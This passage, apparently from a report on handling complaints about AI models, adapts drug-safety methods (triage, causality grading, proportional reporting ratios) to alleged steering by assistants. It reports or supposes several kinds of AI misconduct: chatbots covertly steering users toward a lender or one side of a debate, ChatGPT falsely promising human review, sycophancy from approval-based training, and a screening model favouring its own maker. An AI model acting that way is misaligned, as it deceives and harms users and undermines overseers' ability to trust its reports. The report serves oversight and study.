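Political reports are harder to assess because people disagree about what a fair answer would be. The main study of how partisans judge AI answers is *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected about 180,000 assessments of the answers from 10,007 Americans. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, but Republicans thought it was larger. Respondents saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's.

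If party loyalty explained everything, Democrats should have complained that the answers leaned right. A 1985 study by Vallone, Ross and Lepper found roughly that pattern when pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television news about the 1982 Beirut massacre and each side thought it favoured the other. Democrats instead agreed with Republicans about the direction of the slant, which is fairly good evidence that something in the answers caused this perception, though both groups may have heard beforehand that chatbots lean left. The difference in how much slant they saw looks more like an effect of motivation.

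Respondents judged how the answers came across. An accurate answer will sound slanted if the facts favour one party, so none of this shows that the answers were wrong.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment has the advantage that the truth is known, since the chatbot was trying to persuade everyone. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that it had "tried to manipulate" them, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their opinion of the policy before the chat made a considerable difference. The researchers' statistical model gives a coefficient of −0.47 for each 50 points of initial support on a 100-point scale, so the predicted gap between a complete opponent and a complete supporter is:

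0.47 × 2 = 0.94 points

Showing people the chatbot's actual instructions raised the rating by only 0.66 points compared with the control group. Few participants held extreme views, and the predicted gap in ratings between someone who started at 25 and someone who started at 75 is 0.47 points. The researchers also couldn't assign opinions at random. Opponents may have argued more, prompting the chatbot to try harder to persuade them, which would give them a better reason for the higher rating.

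#### Why a motivated reporter can still be right

In this experiment, the people with the strongest motive to object also came closest to the truth. Participants overall rated manipulation at only 2.8 on average, even though the chatbot had moved opinion in the control group by 12.6 points out of 100. People who dislike an answer have a reason to look for faults in it, while people who like it usually stop reading. If investigators accepted only reports from people with no stake in the subject, they would lose many of the most attentive readers.

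A reporter's motive is also irrelevant to evidence that others can check, such as the conservative research that the Reddit user found after ChatGPT had said it did not exist. Motive is a better reason to doubt the parts of a report for which the reporter's word is the only evidence.

Political motives usually show in the cause a report gives for the AI's behavior. The reporter typically writes a lot about the company's politics and little about the conversation. The report may also arrive soon after a politician or an agency has asked for such complaints, as the FTC did in July 2026. These features are reasons to ask the reporter for the transcript, but they don't show that the report is false.

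A more radical argument is that perceived slant is itself the harm. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measure perception partly because there is no agreed standard of neutrality. People who think an assistant is hostile to them may also ignore it when it is right about a medicine or a polling station, which is harmful whether or not their impression is fair.

The argument justifies counting such complaints, but not using them to measure steering. A developer that trained its model to avoid seeming slanted would be rewarding users' approval, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 update, and might get vaguer answers instead of fairer ones. Users also suspect steering less when it is better hidden, as the book experiment showed. It seems best to record perceived slant as a separate type of complaint and to test any claim about a missing fact on its own.

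### Complaints that cost almost nothing to write

Writing a complaint used to take some effort, which limited the number of complaints and was weak evidence that the writer cared. Language models have removed most of that effort. The best-known example comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that handles complaints about lenders, banks and the credit bureaus that keep people's credit histories. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,657,600 complaints in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025, a fourfold rise in two years. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total.

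The CFPB says the rise in complaints coincides with language models and AI agents that "empower bad actors to flood the system". The rise probably can't all be due to AI, because complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026) lists other causes the CFPB has named, including social media influencers and credit repair companies, some of which charge people for filing complaints and try to hide their involvement.

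In June 2026, the CFPB said it could not rely on the complaints to show what consumers experience unless it fixed these problems. Less than two months later, it announced it would stop publishing the text of complaints. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, asked how the bureau maintained and analysed the data, and the bureau referred it to public documents. The GAO could not verify the bureau's concerns, and judged the data reliable enough to describe trends in the number and type of complaints. But the GAO had tested only for missing entries, obvious errors and consistency with published figures, and a well-written false complaint would pass all of those tests.

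The bureau's own figures don't show that most of the complaints were fraudulent. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, about 8% of those the bureau sent them. One credit reporting company made more than 90% of these returns. Fraudsters may have targeted it, or it may have been quicker than its competitors to call a complaint fraudulent. Companies were also judging complaints against themselves, so they had an interest in the outcome.

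Many of the complaints also led to a correction or other relief. ProPublica reported that in an earlier year, more than half of over 2.3 million credit reporting complaints had ended in relief, or at least 1.15 million. In 2025, the share was 40%, but 5.3 million complaints went to companies, so about 2.1 million ended in relief. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, and relief doesn't prove that a complaint was true, because a company may change a record when arguing would cost more. Still, genuine complaints seem to have increased along with bad ones.

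#### Campaigns and ordinary users

A complaint campaign can start with a scam. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* names a scam that went viral on TikTok in 2025 as a likely cause of that year's surge in complaints to the CFPB. People who complained because of it may have believed their complaints were true.

A campaign can also consist of real people with a real interest. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* describes a go-kart track that was in danger of losing its lease. Its supporters used AI to help send the council 3,682 submissions totalling 345,000 words. The track's operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read them.

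Most people who use AI to write to a government probably do so in good faith. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand to AI. Ten concerned regulatory complaints. Most of the 84 involved ordinary users, some involved people seeking money dishonestly, and a few were organised campaigns. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how much of each surge AI caused, and in some cases demand had begun rising before ChatGPT's release.

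Some of these extra complaints come from people who would otherwise not have known where to write. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, says in heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority* that chatbots have made the authority's services more visible by recommending it to people with privacy problems. But the complaints that chatbots help write often misstate the law, and some cite court rulings that don't exist. An invented ruling is strong evidence that a machine wrote the letter, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a company misused the writer's data.

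Subtler signs of machine writing are less reliable. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined civil complaints that people had filed in US federal courts without a lawyer. Among free-text complaints, those flagged as AI-written had a median citation density of 6.01, compared with 3.98 before AI tools became common and 4.40 for recent unflagged ones. But among complaints on standard court forms, flagged ones had slightly fewer citations than the others. A company that replaces its open complaint box with a form will get tidier reports but will find it harder to tell whether a person or an AI wrote them.

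Length is another sign of machine writing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an AI-text detector on what their participants had typed, and it flagged 6.1% of them. The share rose from 0.7% of people who wrote fewer than 50 words to 18.7% of those who wrote more than 200. The long, detailed reports that investigators most want are therefore the most likely to have been written with AI help. Leaving out the flagged participants barely changed the experiment's results, which suggests that people can use AI to write and still express their own views. Likewise, a borrower with poor English might ask a chatbot to draft the Harrow Lane letter about an extra £90 a month that he really did pay.

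### What a campaign does to the numbers

In the earlier calculation, an assistant steered a million of its 50 million users, and about 13% of the reports were true. Suppose that a campaign now multiplies the false reports by five without adding any true ones:

True reports: 1,460

False reports: 9,800 × 5 = 49,000

Share of reports that are true: 1,460 ÷ (1,460 + 49,000) ≈ 3%

An investigator picking reports at random would need to check about 35 to find a true one, instead of about eight. The total has risen from 11,260 to 50,460, so anyone watching the number of complaints would think the assistant had become far worse, although it had not changed. A real deterioration would be easy to miss. If the assistant began steering two million users instead of one million, about 1,460 more true reports would arrive, increasing the total by only 3%.

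If publicity instead reaches steered users and makes everyone with a suspicion more likely to report it, true and false reports rise together and the share stays at 13%. The Toyota coverage probably had both effects to some degree. Statistical methods can partly correct for a surge, but they can't identify which individual reports are true.

Discarding every report that mentions politics would remove true reports as well as false ones, and the share of true reports lost would depend on the fault. The percentages here are invented. Suppose the campaign is political, so that all 39,200 of its reports mention politics, and that 40% of the other false reports do too. If the assistant is favouring a mortgage lender, perhaps 40% of the true reports will mention politics, because some borrowers blame the government. If it is leaving out one side's research on immigration, the figure might be 90%.

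| Situation | True reports | False reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1,460 | 9,800 | 13% |
| Campaign, no filter | 1,460 | 49,000 | 2.9% |
| Campaign, political reports discarded, mortgage fault | 876 | 5,880 | 13% |
| Campaign, political reports discarded, immigration fault | 146 | 5,880 | 2.4% |

For the mortgage fault, the filter works fairly well. It restores the original share of true reports but loses 584 of them, which investigators may be able to spare. For the immigration fault, it discards 1,314 of the 1,460 true reports and leaves a smaller share of true reports than no filtering would. The filter does worst when the steering is political, because an accurate description of the fault has to mention politics.

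Grouping the reports by allegation would be safer. If all 39,200 campaign reports say that the assistant never mentions credit unions, one test of how it answers questions about credit unions will deal with the whole batch. Matching identical text no longer finds such a batch, because a language model can word each report differently. Staff or software must compare the allegations themselves.

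## Sorting individual reports

Someone has to work out what each report alleges before reports can be compared. This takes eight steps: acknowledge the report, remove duplicates, check that it contains enough to assess, separate what the reporter observed from what they attribute it to, code the report, grade how severe the harm is, grade how likely it is that the product caused it, and set a priority. Drug regulators have done this for decades, and most of the methods here come from them.

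### Acknowledgement and duplicates

The acknowledgement should go out within a day or so, because evidence disappears. The borrower who complained about Harrow Lane needs to know to save the three conversations and leave the assistant's memory alone. The reply shouldn't promise a review that nobody has scheduled. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that people at OpenAI would look at his conversation.

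Whoever opens the report should also look for immediate danger, such as a user who has stopped taking medication on an assistant's advice. A report of immediate danger goes straight to a trained person, and the other steps can happen later.

One event often produces several reports. For a single mortgage, the borrower may have written to the app, the model's developer and a regulator, and the neighbour may have written too. But forty borrowers who each describe Harrow Lane are forty events, even if a chatbot worded all their letters alike. Staff should therefore match reports by the person, date and conversation, not by wording. They should link duplicates instead of deleting them, since the neighbour may mention something the borrower left out.

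### What a report has to contain

The European Medicines Agency's current rules for single reports are in its *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data*, adopted in September 2025. A report is valid if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected medicine and an event. Initials or an age can be enough to show that a real person exists, so the reporter and patient don't have to be named. The reporter can be a friend or relative of the patient. The report doesn't have to explain what caused the event, and a company that receives an incomplete report should try to get the missing information.

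A reasonable equivalent for AI would require a reporter whom staff can contact, an affected user, a named product, and an account of what the assistant said, did or left out. The borrower didn't name the assistant, so the letter meets only three of the four criteria.

That is enough to log a complaint. Checking one takes more:

| Detail | Why it matters | In the Harrow Lane case |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | An update may have removed the fault | The borrower can name the app, but its maker has to supply the version |
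| Date and time | The company can look up which instructions applied | The letter says only "since the spring" |
| Transcript | It records what both sides wrote | It may list cheaper lenders that the borrower skimmed past |
| Settings and memory | A forgotten preference can explain an odd answer | The borrower may once have asked for a local branch |
| What the user expected | The answer may have broken a promise about the product | The borrower may have expected a search of the whole market |
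| What the user did as a result | It connects the answer to the harm | The borrower took the loan, on a date the lender can confirm |

Staff should ask for these details but not insist on them. A form that required a transcript might have turned away the mother in Utah, who was describing her son's conversations, not her own. A report button inside the app could fill in the version and date automatically.

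### Consent and private chats

A conversation about remortgaging contains the borrower's income and debts, and perhaps details of a divorce. Someone who shares it to support a complaint hasn't agreed to let an engineer read their other chats. The desk should ask separately for permission to read the conversation, read the stored memory, pass either to a regulator or researcher, and use them to train a model. It should still consider the complaint if the user refuses any request after the first.

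Removing names does not fully solve the problem. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which writes guidance on drug safety, warns in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) that language models could help people re-identify patients. One of its case studies describes a workable compromise in which a drug company removed personal details before software translated each report, but the local team that received the report kept the original in case it needed to contact the reporter. The researchers who analysed the Human Line Project's anonymised accounts had no similar way to get back to a transcript.

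Transcripts can also expose people who never used the assistant, such as a partner whose messages the user pasted in. A relative can't consent to sharing another adult's transcript, but the desk can log the relative's account and invite the user to add the conversation. A company may have to open a chat without consent because somebody is in danger, and it should tell users in advance when it would do so.

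### Separating and coding the observation

Some reports contain an attribution and almost no observation. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had talked to a deliberately manipulative chatbot. One described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." A desk that received this report should record the feeling and ask which message produced it.

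Coding means assigning each report a standard label so that staff can find similar reports later. Smith and colleagues use a list of 17 manipulative tactics, such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, grouped into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. Their interviewees found the three groups easy to understand and looked up the specific tactic only when they wanted it, so a complaint form could show the groups first and make the specific tactics optional to view. Smith and colleagues built the list for emotional manipulation, so staff would probably want their own codes for omissions.

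The code should describe what the user observed. "Recommended one lender, named no cheaper one" is a good code for the borrower's letter. A reviewer who coded it as "Hidden advertising" would be accepting the borrower's theory, and anyone who later searched for missing lenders would not find the letter.

### How coding obscured reports about paroxetine

After the BBC broadcast a documentary in October 2002 about paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in Britain as Seroxat, viewers sent in 1,374 emails. *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs* (Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues, 2002) analysed these together with 862 messages from a website forum. Most were about serious mood disorders or the symptoms people had when they tried to stop taking the drug.

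Medawar and Herxheimer (2003), in *A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users*, then compared these accounts with reports from doctors and other professionals to the Yellow Card scheme, which collects suspected drug reactions in the UK. The scheme did not accept reports directly from patients because the regulator considered "medical interpretation of the suspected reaction" to be "vital". It gave Medawar and Herxheimer its entries for 1990 to 2002, including 1,370 on withdrawal and 92 on suicidal behaviour.

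Patients most often described withdrawal as electric shocks in the head. Only 56 of the 1,370 professional entries used the word "electric", and the database's standard term for the sensation was "paraesthesia", which also covers ordinary pins and needles. Staff had filed six other cases as "electric shock", among the injuries and poisonings, as if the shocks had come from an electrical source. They had filed four more withdrawal cases under "travel sickness" and one under "heat stroke".

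The record of timing was worse. The database had a field for the number of days between the first dose and the reaction, which made little sense for a reaction to stopping. One entry gave 181 days for a patient who had killed himself four days after abruptly coming off the drug. When Medawar and Herxheimer read the free text of the 91 separate reports of suicidal behaviour, they found that many followed a change in the amount of drug in the body:

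Days 1–2 of treatment: 14

Days 3–7 of treatment: 8

After a dose increase: 11

During withdrawal: 16

Total: 49 of 91, or 54%

The regulator, the MHRA, disputed much of this. In its reply, *Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), it conceded that "paraesthesia" misrepresented what people had reported, and it corrected the six entries. But it said its assessors searched related terms together and read the free text and the original card whenever they investigated a risk. In the early 1990s, they had noticed a possible link between this class of drugs and suicidal behaviour.

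So the codes may have misled the regulator's own staff less than Medawar and Herxheimer feared, but they still misled someone. In 1993 the regulator told doctors about withdrawal on the basis of 78 reports, and its list of symptoms included insomnia, tremor and confusion. Among the first 78 entries, Medawar and Herxheimer found three mentions of insomnia, three of tremor and two of confusion. They also found five mentions of electric shocks, which are missing from the passage they quote.

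The 49 cases are much weaker evidence about the drug itself. Doctors start an antidepressant or raise the dose when a patient is doing badly, so suicidal behaviour would cluster around those dates even if the drug were harmless. Medawar and Herxheimer were also looking for this pattern, because the patients' emails had suggested it. A television programme had prompted those patients to write, and the researchers accept that individual patients sometimes exaggerate or get things wrong.

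Even so, the hypothesis came from patients, and the professionals' reports supported it in ways that the coded fields did not show. Medawar and Herxheimer also cite a 1996 finding by the Dutch Pharmacovigilance Foundation that patients reported nine previously unidentified suspected reactions to paroxetine as often as professionals did, and generally sooner. When the MHRA replied, it was planning to pilot direct reporting by patients.

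An AI complaints desk should keep the reporter's unedited words searchable alongside any codes it adds. It should also be careful about the terms it offers reporters. Drug companies preferred "discontinuation" to "withdrawal", and the term rose from about 1% of the first 500 withdrawal entries to about 12% of more recent ones. If an AI company's form offered "personalisation issue" as a category, many users would probably tick it.

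### Grading severity

The EMA counts an event as serious if it is fatal or life-threatening, puts or keeps the patient in hospital, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Other important medical events can also count, such as those that need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. An event is life-threatening only if the patient was actually in danger of dying, not if it might have killed them had it been worse.

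Most of this carries over to AI, but the medical list doesn't cover the loss of money, a legal right or a vote. The borrower's £90 a month wouldn't count as serious under it, so an AI scale needs its own grades for such losses.

### Grading causality

*Causality assessment* means grading how likely the product is to have caused the event in a single report. By 2008, researchers had described 34 methods, and they still don't agree on which is best. Two are used often. In one, the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, an assessor weighs the whole case and picks one of six categories.

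| Category | For a drug | For the Harrow Lane letter |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and it returns when the patient takes the drug again | The transcripts show the tilt, it returns on retrying, and nothing else explains it |
| Probable | The timing fits and other causes are unlikely | As above, but nobody has retried |
| Possible | The timing fits, but something else could explain the event | The borrower once asked for a local branch |
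| Unlikely | The timing is improbable, or another cause is more plausible | The borrower had applied to Harrow Lane before asking the assistant |
| Conditional | The assessor is waiting for more information | Staff have asked for the transcripts |
| Unassessable | The information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can get more | The borrower deleted the chats and can't name the app |

The letter is "conditional" when it arrives. Suppose the borrower then sends the transcripts, which show all three recommendations, and says the loan application followed a week after the last one. A staff member asks the same question with the borrower's settings, which include a stored preference for a local branch, and gets Harrow Lane again.

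The second method, which Naranjo published in 1981, replaces overall judgement with ten questions. Each answer earns points, and "don't know" earns none.

| Naranjo question | Yes | No | Harrow Lane answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier conclusive reports exist? | +1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes, the borrower applied afterwards | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | No, the loan still costs the same | 0 |
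| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Yes, Harrow Lane came up on retrying | +2 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Yes, the stored preference | −1 |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Nobody has tried without the suspected influence | 0 |
| 7. Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent | 0 |
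| 9. Has the patient reacted this way before? | +1 | 0 | Unknown | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 | Yes, the transcripts | +1 |

The total is 4, so the case is "possible". A score of 9 or more is "definite", 5 to 8 is "probable", 1 to 4 is "possible", and zero or less is "doubtful". Without the stored preference, question 5 would add 2 points instead of subtracting 1, and the total of 7 would make the case "probable".

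The questions about timing, recurrence and other explanations carry over well. Recurrence is the easiest of the three to check for an assistant, whereas drug reports seldom include it. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, found evidence that a reaction had returned in only 6,228 of 1,484,350 US reports from 2024, or 0.4%. The questions about dose and blood tests have no counterpart, and the one about stopping helps little, because a rash may fade after a patient stops taking a drug, but a five-year mortgage deal stays in place after a user stops using the assistant. Dropping those three questions cuts the maximum score from 13 to 10, so a desk that kept the threshold of 9 would almost never rate a complaint "definite".

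A single score also combines two questions that are hard to separate in medicine but easy to separate here: whether the assistant favoured Harrow Lane, and whether that cost the borrower £90 a month. A retry helps answer only the first, since it can't show whether this borrower would have chosen differently or could have had the neighbour's rate. It would be better to grade the two separately. In this case the bias is "possible", and the loss stays "conditional" until someone finds out what other lenders would have charged. Neither grade indicates whether anybody paid for the recommendation.

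### A proposed priority rule

The rule below is an untested proposal. Reports of immediate danger bypass it. For all other reports, staff add up the points for severity, number of users exposed, novelty and vulnerability.

| Points | Severity for one user | Users exposed | Novelty | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Annoyance | Under 1,000 | Known, with a fix under way | Most users could check the answer |
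| 1 | Small or reversible loss | 1,000 to 99,999 | Known, but more frequent or in a new group | Many users couldn't easily check it |
| 2 | Large loss, or lasting damage to work or relationships | 100,000 to 9,999,999 | New | Mainly children or people in crisis |
| 3 | Serious injury or illness | 10 million or more | | |

If 200,000 people a year ask the app about mortgages, the Harrow Lane complaint would score 2 for severity, 2 for exposure, 2 for novelty and 1 for vulnerability, or 7 in all. A report that a user needed surgery after following bad advice about a home repair would score only 3 if the fault is already known, appears only with a rare setting and will be gone in the next update.

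Sorting by severity alone would put the injury first, which looks right for these two cases. The trouble comes when there are many of them. If the desk can investigate 20 reports a week and receives 25 about injuries, it will never open the Harrow Lane file. Meanwhile, if one in ten of those 200,000 people takes a loan that costs £90 a month too much, the combined loss is:

20,000 × £90 = £1.8 million a month

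No single letter would mention a figure like that, and each borrower's complaint would look like a minor dispute.

Staff won't know at first how many people received a tilted answer. They can start by counting everyone who could have received one, in this case everyone who asked about mortgages, and lower the number as tests rule people out. To decide whether a problem is new, they can borrow a rule from EMA, under which a company that isn't sure whether a reaction is already on a drug's label must treat it as unexpected.

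The score excludes the causality grade because, at this stage, the grade depends heavily on how well the user documented the complaint, and people with more education or confidence probably document theirs better. The grade is more useful for deciding which of several similar letters to test first.

Some people may object that the weights are arbitrary. Adding points also implies that enough exposure can outweigh a serious injury, which some will reject. They could instead sort reports by severity and reserve, say, a fifth of investigations for modest harms that may affect many users. This is cruder than scoring, but it would also get the Harrow Lane letter read.

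### How much of this software can do

Several tests in drug safety have measured how well software handles these steps. CIOMS describes the first three in the table.

| Task | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying details from documents into a form | GPT-4, in a drug company's pilot | Staff corrected 2.4 of 69.4 details per case |
| Finding duplicates | An early version of a regulator's matching algorithm | It found 77% of known duplicate pairs in one set of reports and 13% in another |
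| Judging whether a drug caused an event | A statistical model trained on 50,000 cases | It found 90% of the cases that experts had blamed on the drug, and experts agreed with 77.8% of its positive calls |
| Choosing a WHO-UMC category | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 models | 58.3% to 80.4% matched the experts' choice |
| Answering the Naranjo questions | TinyLlama, a very small language model | 56.7% overall agreement with experts |

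Language models are already useful for the clerical work. Even GPT-4, an old model, saved the company about 20 minutes per case. But each case needed 2.4 corrections on average, so a typical form contained an error, and a wrong date could lead an investigator to examine the wrong version of an assistant. The company had people check every entry.

At least 95% of the pairs the duplicate finder flagged were real duplicates, but its weakness was that it missed others. Engineers later improved it, and it has now screened more than 30 million reports. However, CIOMS notes that the regulator still lacked a solid plan for checking the daily output.

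Judging causality is harder. Ha and colleagues gave the models 337 pairs of a drug and an event, which three experts had graded independently. The highest accuracy was 80.4%, but the experts had graded 60.8% of the pairs "unlikely", so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten the weakest set-up. The most accurate set-up did well on "certain", "probable" and "unlikely" but scored only 0.293 out of 1 on "possible", by a measure that penalises both missed cases and false ones. The borrower's letter fell into the "possible" category, and many steering complaints are likely to as well.

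The experts found this difficult too. In a first practice round they fell short of the moderate agreement that Ha and colleagues required, so they had to discuss the criteria and try again. The cases were also tidier than real complaints, with complete dates for every drug. Ha and colleagues recommend the models for preliminary triage but not for independent decisions. Newer models would probably do better, but they still couldn't grade a conversation that the user didn't send.

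*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* suggests that people should concentrate on whether something else could have caused the event. TinyLlama did worst on that question, which changed the Harrow Lane score by three points. It agreed with the experts more than 90% of the time on questions such as whether the patient had taken a placebo.

None of these tests used complaints about AI assistants. A desk automating its sorting would have to measure the errors on its own reports and decide which it could tolerate, since missing a duplicate does little harm but missing a report of danger could lead to a death. If software fails to recognise serious cases, CIOMS suggests that people reread everything it has marked as non-serious until someone has fixed the problem.

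### When the company's own model does the screening

An AI company will be tempted to screen complaints with its own model, because this is cheap and keeps private conversations inside the company. But the company may prefer a screener that finds few faults, and the model may have the same fault it is supposed to detect. If its training text made it favor Harrow Lane, it will probably rate a recommendation of Harrow Lane as sensible.

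In Betley and colleagues' experiment on the "AI bubble", one of the models favoured its own maker. The experiment did not involve complaints, but it gives some reason for concern that a model screening complaints would do the same. A company could test its screener directly by submitting the same complaint many times and changing only the name of the product. If the screener gives lower priority to complaints about the company's own assistant, the difference measures the bias.

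Medawar and Herxheimer had a similar worry about medicines, because the agency that approved drugs also assessed reports of their harms. They objected to regulators who worked in secret and could "judge in their own cause". They were also uneasy that drug companies had passed on 32 of the 35 reports labelled "non-accidental overdose", a category separate from suicidal behaviour. They couldn't tell whether the companies were finding cases that would otherwise have gone unreported, or whether professionals preferred to report through a company.

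Outsiders have even less information about chatbots. Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that users' feedback goes only to the vendors, who treat it as commercially sensitive. Reiter wants governments to make companies report safety problems formally.

Using a competitor's model would remove the most obvious conflict, but it would also send the borrower's finances to another company. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, avoids that. Whichever model does the screening, people outside the product team should read a random sample of what it rejects. Suppose it rejects 5,000 complaints, and reviewers read 200 of them and find two that describe real faults:

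5,000 × 2 ÷ 200 = 50

In that case, the screener has probably discarded about 50 such complaints, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 180.

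## Finding patterns across many reports

Checking one complaint about Harrow Lane can show what the assistant told one borrower, but not whether a new version leaves out cheaper options more often than earlier ones. To learn that, staff have to compare many coded reports. The usual method in drug safety is *disproportionality analysis*, which tests whether one kind of complaint makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others.

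### The proportional reporting ratio

Suppose a company has coded 7,000 reports about its assistant. The numbers are invented.

| | Cheaper options omitted | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 (a) | 970 (b) | 1,000 |
| Other versions | 60 (c) | 5,940 (d) | 6,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the share of omission complaints in the first row by the share in the second:

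PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 3% ÷ 1% = 3.0

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, and gives nearly the same answer when the complaint is rare:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (60 ÷ 5,940) ≈ 3.1

Chance could produce a high ratio, so analysts also calculate *chi-squared*, which measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the version made no difference. Omission complaints make up 90 of the 7,000 reports, so the new version should have about 12.9 of them. It has 30, which is 17.1 too many, and each of the other three cells is off by the same amount. Chi-squared squares this gap, divides it by the expected count in each cell, and adds up the results:

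17.1² ÷ 12.9 + 17.1² ÷ 77.1 + 17.1² ÷ 987.1 + 17.1² ÷ 5,922.9 ≈ 27

Chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more less than one time in twenty, and a value of 27 almost never.

The conventional screen comes from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001). It requires at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4, so the new version passes easily. Evans and colleagues tried the screen on UK reports about 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals in three years. On further evaluation, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the patient's underlying disease, and 17%, or about 82, needed more investigation. An AI company should expect a similar mixture, including many signals of faults it already knows about.

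Researchers still use these thresholds. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies them to Japanese reports and adds a correction for testing many combinations of drug and reaction. The correction matters because a company that compared 50 products on 40 kinds of complaint would run 2,000 tests, and about 90 would reach a chi-squared of 4 by chance, though fewer would also meet the other two conditions.

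A PRR of 3 is a reason to read the 30 reports, which might all concern one mortgage app. It doesn't mean that the new version omits cheaper options three times as often. Studies that compared these ratios with the real risks of drugs found only weak to moderate correlations. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) calls such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" to distinguish it from a safety signal, which also requires somebody to read the reports.

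### Small counts

Ratios are unreliable when there are few reports. Suppose a small app has five reports, and one alleges an omission. If omissions make up 1% of all reports in the database, the expected number is 0.05, so that one report gives a ratio of 20.

Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that nothing is unusual and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre both use methods of this kind. A simple version, given in *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents*, adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number:

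Small app: 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 becomes 1.5 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 2.7

New version: 30 ÷ 12.9 ≈ 2.3 becomes 30.5 ÷ 13.4 ≈ 2.3

The adjustment nearly removes the small app's result and hardly changes the new version's. (The new version scores 2.3 here instead of 3 because this method compares it with the whole database, including its own reports.) But the adjustment also makes a real fault in a small product take longer to detect.

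### How a viral post can hide a fault

Now suppose that a post about the older versions goes viral, and 300 people write in to say that those versions leave out cheaper options. The new version still has 30 omission complaints out of 1,000, but the other versions now have 360 out of 6,300:

PRR = 3% ÷ 5.7% ≈ 0.5

The signal has disappeared, and the new version now looks better than the others. This is *masking*, in which a large number of reports about one product hides a problem with another. The Bayesian adjustment doesn't help, because the problem lies in the comparison group, not the size of the count.

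Masking can be severe in real data. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu et al., 2026) searched 20.7 million reports to the FDA for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone that has lost its blood supply. As a check, the study included 34 drugs with no plausible link to it, such as antihistamines and statins. Their RORs should have been scattered around 1, but all 34 were below 1, with a median of 0.16. A few heavily reported drugs had raised the average that every other drug was compared with. Removing the reports about those drugs raised the other estimates about 2.35-fold.

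This may be an extreme case, since *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. Methylphenidate made up 51.3% of that study's comparison pool, but it still showed no strong signal when the researchers tested for masking by comparing it with all children's reports instead. But a database of complaints about AI would probably be smaller and less varied than a national drug database. If most of the reports concerned ChatGPT, as the Human Line Project's did, one viral post about it could distort the results for every other assistant.

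The company in the example could find the masked signal by recalculating the PRR from the reports that arrived before the post. Calculating the ratio every week would also help, because a fall from 3 to 0.5 within days is more likely to reflect a change in reporting than a change in the assistant.

### When publicity creates the signal

If the viral post had been about the new version instead, the same 300 complaints would have raised the PRR from 3 to about 25. Lawsuits had this effect in Qi and colleagues' data. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, had an ROR of 157.9 for osteonecrosis, but lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. The ROR was 6.33 among reports from health professionals. It was 6.24 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's, which both contain fewer reports solicited by lawyers. Litigation therefore probably explains most of the US figure, but not all.

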